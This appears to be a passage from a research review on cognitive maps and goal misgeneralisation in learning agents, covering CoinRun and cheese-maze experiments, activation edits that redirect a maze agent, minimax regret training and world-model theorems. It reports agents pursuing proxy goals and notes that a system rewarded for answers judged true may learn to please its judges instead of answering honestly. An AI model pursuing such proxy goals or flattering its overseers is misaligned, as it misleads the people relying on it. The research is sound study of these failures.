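One experiment tested whether transformers could infer the reverse of a fact they had learned in training. They were trained from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, using 20 relations, such as "contains", and their reverses. The training data included 20,000 forward statements and 19,800 reversed ones, which left 200 reversed statements for the test. The transformers could recall the forward statements and reverse a statement given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 they had not seen.

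The researchers then added memory by putting relevant past statements, along with some irrelevant ones, back into the prompt during training and testing. The network now did very well on the missing reversals, but it had to learn to use the added statements. When the researchers removed the training sequences that contained both a statement and its reverse, the network with memory scored only about 12%.

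The paper also applies the idea to navigation, using the mazes in which agents pass five objects that are never their goals there during training. The researchers chose a different five for each maze, so agents could still learn to find each object as a goal in other mazes. They also trained the agents to reproduce or predict their observations, which encouraged the agents to store what they passed.

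The agents could still find the trained goals from new starting points, but they were much worse at finding the five other objects. Some of their successes probably came from exploring until they happened to see the object. Giving the agents memories of relevant past episodes helped significantly, whether they were trained by reward or trained to imitate the best routes. But they were still far less successful at finding these objects than the trained goals.

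The researchers suggest that memory helped less here because the agent must work out a long series of actions rather than recall one fact. Lepori and colleagues' results suggest another possible reason: a remembered episode records a walk through the maze, and even large language models have trouble turning a walk into a usable layout.

This account is compatible with networks sometimes reusing what they learn. The training data for the Manhattan network trained on random walks included destinations all over the city, so training favoured knowledge that was useful for many goals. In the memory experiments, the researchers chose the relevant episodes. An agent on its own would have to recognise which of its past experiences are relevant, and that may be just as hard.

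### Writing the map down

Writing out its reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers, and each written step becomes part of the text it can use. When a model writes "wing is two steps below city", it states explicitly what the walk only implied, and models use information best when it is stated explicitly. Qin and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it.

How a model writes out its reasoning seems to affect how well it plans. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a format in which models first wrote out a "cognitive map" of a grid. Models trained to use the map format could handle grids larger than those in training, but models trained on ordinary reasoning could not. None of the general models tested could produce useful maps when given up to four examples in a prompt, so the skill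 required special training at the time.

In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of written reasoning depended on the model. Removing the reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse at both predicting the next word and applying the rules. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better without it, perhaps because its reasoning had led it to a wrong layout. The researchers could not examine either model's activations, so it is unclear whether the reasoning made up for a missing internal map or helped the model use one.

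To test whether a model forms a map and uses it, researchers could ask it to write the coordinates of every word before it sees the rule. If the map is wrong but the answer fits it, the model made its error in working out the layout. If the map is right but the answer is wrong, the model failed to use the map. Researchers could also swap two words in the written map and check whether the answer changes accordingly, which would be a causal intervention on the text instead of the activations.

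The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.2, so its successors may do better. Many models also now work as agents inside surrounding code that manages information between steps and lets the model use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. Such an agent could save a list of connections between places in a file and run an ordinary search program to find a route. It could then pass most of the tests for place learning, including those with new starting points and blocked paths, even if the model's activations never contained a map of the whole layout.

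## Which goal does an agent pursue when its environment changes?

To navigate, an agent needs a map, a representation of its goal, and a rule that uses both to choose actions. Training shapes all three at once, so an agent can finish training with a good map and the wrong goal.

The formula for the successor representation separates the three:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

The table M describes how the agent gets around, the list R marks the goal, and the agent moves to the state with the highest value. Outcome devaluation changes R but not M, and Banino and colleagues similarly gave their agent a false goal code. By contrast, the Manhattan networks trained on shortest paths represented the goal's direction roughly but lacked a good map.

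### Three agents and a moved piece of cheese

Suppose an agent trains in a maze where it always starts in the south-west corner and always finds cheese in the north-east corner. It could earn full reward by learning any of the following:

- a list of moves that leads from the start to the cheese
- a map, with the north-east corner stored as the goal
- a map, with cheese stored as the goal, wherever it lies.

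In the formula, an agent that has stored the corner as its goal always has a 1 in R for the corner square, while an agent that has stored the cheese puts the 1 at whichever square it sees cheese on.

| What the agent has learned | Only the cheese moves | The cheese moves, and the start or walls change |
|---|---|---|
| List of moves | Goes to the old corner | Runs into walls or ends up somewhere arbitrary |
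| Map with a place as the goal | Goes to the old corner | Finds a good route to the old corner |
| Map with an object as the goal | Goes to the cheese | Finds a good route to the cheese |

If only the cheese moves, an agent following a memorised list of moves and an agent using a map with a place as its goal will both go to the old corner. To tell them apart, the start or the walls must change too. A better map would help the second agent reach the old corner from more places, but it would not correct the goal.

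In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the behaviour in the middle row of the table goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts competently in new conditions but earns little reward because it pursues the wrong goal. An agent that has memorised a list of moves has a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a capability failure, which can only cause accidents, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

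They also proposed a way to use behaviour to tell the two failures apart. For each path through a 20 × 20 grid, they compared two explanations. In one, an agent heads for a particular square but makes some random moves. In the other, a "device" moves based only on what is in the square in front of it, which is a simple form of response learning.

The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 99.99% both for paths to the real goal and for paths to the goal's old location, but only 6.7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths with a program rather than by training agents, so the test checks the measure itself. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

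### Ignoring the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues had used to study memorisation. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

When the researchers put the coin at a random reachable place in new levels, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They could still avoid enemies and cross gaps. The agents had learned to handle new layouts by training on many levels, but they could not learn to look for the coin this way, because going to the end had worked in every training level.

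Agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end collected it slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a small advantage like this may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were partly aiming for the coin.

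Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was trying to go right or to reach the end wall. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary level, so they built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The agent kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so it seems to have learned a direction rather than a place.

The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and guided training. Its estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and across 950 images they did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The network had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, using a direction to choose actions and a location to predict reward.

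### The corner where the cheese used to be

Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches the example at the start of this section. They trained agents in computer-generated mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random in new mazes, the agents ignored it and went to the top right corner.

These agents had no memory between steps, but they saw the whole maze in every image. They therefore knew the layout only in the sense that they could find a route through a maze they could see, and they could also do this in mazes with new walls.

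In Tolman's terms, an agent looks like a place learner if it goes to the same part of the room, whatever turns that takes. A rat that does this in the plus-maze passes the test because the experimenters left the food in the same place, but the maze agent fails because its designers wanted it to find the cheese wherever it was. Rats made the same kind of mistake in the water maze when they lingered where the platform had been.

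The maze agents always start in the bottom left, and going up and right from anywhere in a maze eventually leads to the top right corner. They could therefore have learned a direction rather than a place, as the CoinRun agents apparently did. A maze that extended beyond the usual corner could distinguish the two explanations, as the permeable wall did.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying partly on location until the region was quite large. This is surprising because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. CoinRun agents needed much less variety, so there may be no general rule about how much variety is enough.

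If both of these goals earn the same reward in training, that reward cannot show which one the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and applies it to honesty. If people reward a system for answers they judge to be true, it may learn to predict their judgement instead of answering honestly. Even if their judgements were always correct in training, the two goals could later lead to different answers.

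### When two objects compete

A goal stored as an object can also be ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it favoured colour over shape. The researchers excluded trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

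*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference in simpler 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. It also found that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of competence. Experimenters therefore need to measure an agent's ability as well as its preference.

In another task, agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and received reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The agent seemed to have learned to treat collecting keys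 as a goal rather than as a means of earning reward.

An agent that plans can also choose bad sub-goals. Some planning agents generate places or situations to aim for on the way to a goal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of these agents accept targets they can't reach. Adding a component that rejects targets it estimates to be unreachable significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. Such a component would not help with the corner or the keys, because the agent could reach them.

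### Two goals inside one network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of the maze agents. The agent had trained in mazes with the cheese placed at random within the top right 5 × 5 squares. Its network had 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights.

The researchers looked at about 5,000 new mazes in which the cheese lay outside this 5 × 5 region and the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was not simply seeking the corner. But agents that had trained with cheese in only the top right square or the top right 2 × 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the 5 × 5 region.

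Three distances helped to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the paths divide
- the straight-line distance to the cheese from that same square.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was longer. A statistical model using all three was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese.

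The number of steps to the cheese should matter to an agent that discounts later rewards, but the straight-line distance should not, because the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as evidence that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. This evidence is fairly weak, because leaving that distance out lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In similar models for 13 agents trained with different cheese regions, it had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

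### Moving the goal without moving the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high where the cheese was.

The researchers then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should change the agent's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the agent's preferred action where the paths divide changed in 40% of cases when the location differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also seem to carry other information.

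The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set an activation in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This resembles the false-goal experiment with Banino and colleagues' agent, but the edit is far smaller and affects units that the researchers had already linked to the goal.

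To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the agent would take each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. They then took the geometric mean of these probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Even an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.695 has only about a 2.6% chance of following a ten-step path without a mistake, although it might still arrive by a less direct route.

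The edits worked best for squares near the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese at the chosen square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

They could also weaken one goal without removing the other. They recorded the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activations as the agent moved. In many mazes, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more often. Adding a similar difference, based on a maze with a path to the extreme top right, drew the agent towards that corner, but subtracting it did not push the agent away.

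The experiments show that an agent can have more than one goal, and that the layout influences which one it pursues. It may therefore be too simple to speak of "the agent's goal", much as it was too simple to call Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats "response learners". The experiments show less about how the network finds its way, because the researchers traced the cheese's location but not how the network calculates a route.

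### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train systems in stages, each with a different objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested how earlier stages affect an agent's later preferences. Brown and Young trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

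This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. The researchers then had each agent play 100 episodes with every possible pair of objects, choosing between the two objects in each pair. There were 276 pairs, because the objects included colours and shapes that were not part of any training goal.

To find out whether the preferences were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent:

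probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If object A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The researchers estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair, and were right for 89.7% of them. Training had never required the agents to choose between these objects, so this consistency was not guaranteed.

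Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Image resolution may explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues' agents saw a 25 × 25 grid in an image 64 pixels wide, which leaves fewer than three pixels across each square, barely enough to distinguish a line from a gem. Brown and Young's images were 128 pixels wide and showed a much smaller maze, with about 16 pixels across each square. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing only the resolution.

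Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, but it valued the second goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have. A similar effect in animals is called blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

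### Predicting what an agent will prefer

Brown and Young developed a simple model of these effects, called latent policy gradients, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value to a target level and divides the increase between its features, giving more to features that the network learns easily.

Suppose the target is 5 and shape receives four times as much of the increase as colour does. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

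| Value | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Cross shape | 4 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 |
| Ring shape | 0 | 3.2 |
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 |
| Red ring | 1 | 5 |

When training on the ring begins, the agent already values red at 1, so the red ring needs only 4 more to reach the target. The ring shape receives 3.2 of this, less than the 4 it would have received without the earlier training. The agent's value for the cross shape stays the same because no crosses appear in the second stage. The agent ends up valuing the red cross more than the red ring it has just trained on, and would choose the cross about 69% of the time. This preference would not show during the second stage, when the agent has no red cross to choose.

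The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It describes each agent with ten changing quantities, while the agent's network has 4.8 million weights. The researchers fitted the model's 57 shared settings to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler models the researchers tried. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could also predict the preferences of agents with two stages.

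The order of training mattered less than it might appear from the table, since a version of the model that treated both stages as simultaneous did nearly as well. The study used one type of network, one training method and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. It also compared objects only with other objects, so it does not show whether a place learned early in training would persist in the same way.

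Consistent preferences don't show how an agent reaches its goals. An agent with a map and an agent that is drawn towards certain shapes could have the same scores.

### Training on the levels where goals differ

In CoinRun, a small share of levels with misplaced coins was enough to correct the agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such levels are even rarer, and whether a different training objective could make better use of them.

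Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner still averages about 0.99. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this average, so it provides only a weak signal to correct the agent. The paper's first theorem shows that training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels with the cheese away from the corner is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the best possible average. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is.

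The proposed remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent earns:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

Minimax regret training is designed to minimize the agent's highest regret on any level. The corner-seeking agent's regret is highest, at 1, on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so training concentrates on those levels even if they are rare.

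The second theorem shows that an agent trained in this way cannot badly misgeneralise. The proof is short when the agent can see the whole level. Some policy then achieves the best possible return on every level, so its largest regret is zero. If training brings the agent's largest regret within a small amount ε of zero, the agent falls short of the best possible return by at most ε on any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training.

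This guarantee applies only to levels that training could have used, and only if the reward on those levels is correct. Designers don't need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but before deploying the agent they need a way to produce levels where that goal fails.

### How well the remedy works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The researchers varied the share of unusual levels in training from 0.001% to 10%.

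In the corner and key tasks, agents given ordinary training on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were unusual. In the dish task, 1% was enough to correct them. The corner result shows that a small share of unusual levels, such as the 2% that worked in CoinRun, won't always correct an agent.

The researchers compared this with two methods that look for levels with high regret. One keeps a collection of these levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also makes small changes to them to produce similar levels. In the corner task, both methods taught the agent to find the cheese when only 1% of levels were unusual.

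However, regret is difficult to measure because the best possible return is usually unknown. The researchers estimated it from the highest return the agent had ever earned on that level. Suppose a level has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one. If it continues to open one, its estimated regret is zero, so the training program gives that level no priority. In the key task, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training when it used these estimates.

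When the researchers instead calculated the best return exactly, the same method worked well in all three tasks, even with the smallest nonzero share of unusual levels they tested. It could work without any unusual levels in the original training set, but only if its edits could create them. Part of the remaining difficulty is therefore finding and recognising the right levels, which is harder outside a small grid world.

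*CoinRun* describes an agent that continued to learn in levels with misplaced coins, but without any information about reward there, and learned to go for the coin. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' agents, it had experience of the test levels, so the result does not show how it would behave when it first encountered them.

### Agents that must have a model

These remedies correct the agent's goal, while a separate line of work concerns what the agent must know about its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can pursue many different goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its training method or design.

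The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states must stay the same over time. The agent sees the current state, receives a description of a goal, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as visiting one place, taking a certain action there and then visiting another. It can also include alternatives, and the agent has to complete only one of them. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest alternative. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

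The theorem says that someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. If the agent can handle goals about ten times as deep, with n = 1,001, the limit falls to about 0.024. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model if it does so for deep enough goals.

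The model may still miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error could be almost five times that probability.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove their result by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and the agent must push it ten times. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times.

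| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A perfect agent changes its bet when r reaches 7. An observer who sees the change can conclude that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow this range. An imperfect agent may change at a slightly different point, so the error depends on δ.

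Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below a half, and the estimate is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives, rather than the original bets, which combine a very large number of possible sequences.

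The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to produce each outcome. It doesn't need to know whether that likelihood is 90% or 20%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. This is close to response learning, because the agent needs only a stored action for each state and desired outcome.

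An agent can also fall outside the theorem because it has too few goals. A rat that has memorised one long route is not short-sighted, but it can't follow instructions to go somewhere else. The shortest-path networks in Manhattan could reach many destinations but handled detours badly. They would probably have failed at goals such as "go to this corner, turn north, then continue to the station", which the theorem requires an agent to handle.

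*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is good at only some goals, its choices may be compatible with more than one model of the environment. Observers may still be able to recover the parts of the model that matter most to the agent's success, such as a bottleneck that many routes share. The recovered model would be closer to one of Tolman's strip-maps than to a complete map.

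### A model without a goal

The theorem does not show which goal an agent will pursue. The observer supplies the goals, and the proof assumes that the agent pursues each one competently. The maze agent would violate this assumption if it went to the corner when people asked it for cheese.

The recovered model contains only the probabilities of moving between states. It could be used to calculate M for any policy in the formula at the start of this section, but it does not include R, so an agent seeking cheese and an agent seeking the corner could have the same model. Richens and colleagues also note that their result proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

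The theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, while goal misgeneralisation appears when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions in one maze and still have a poor model of what would happen if someone altered it.

A recovered model could still help people find an agent's goal. They could use it to infer the rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But one environment is usually not enough to identify the goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, even an observer with a perfect model of the maze has to move the cheese to tell whether the agent is seeking the cheese or the corner.
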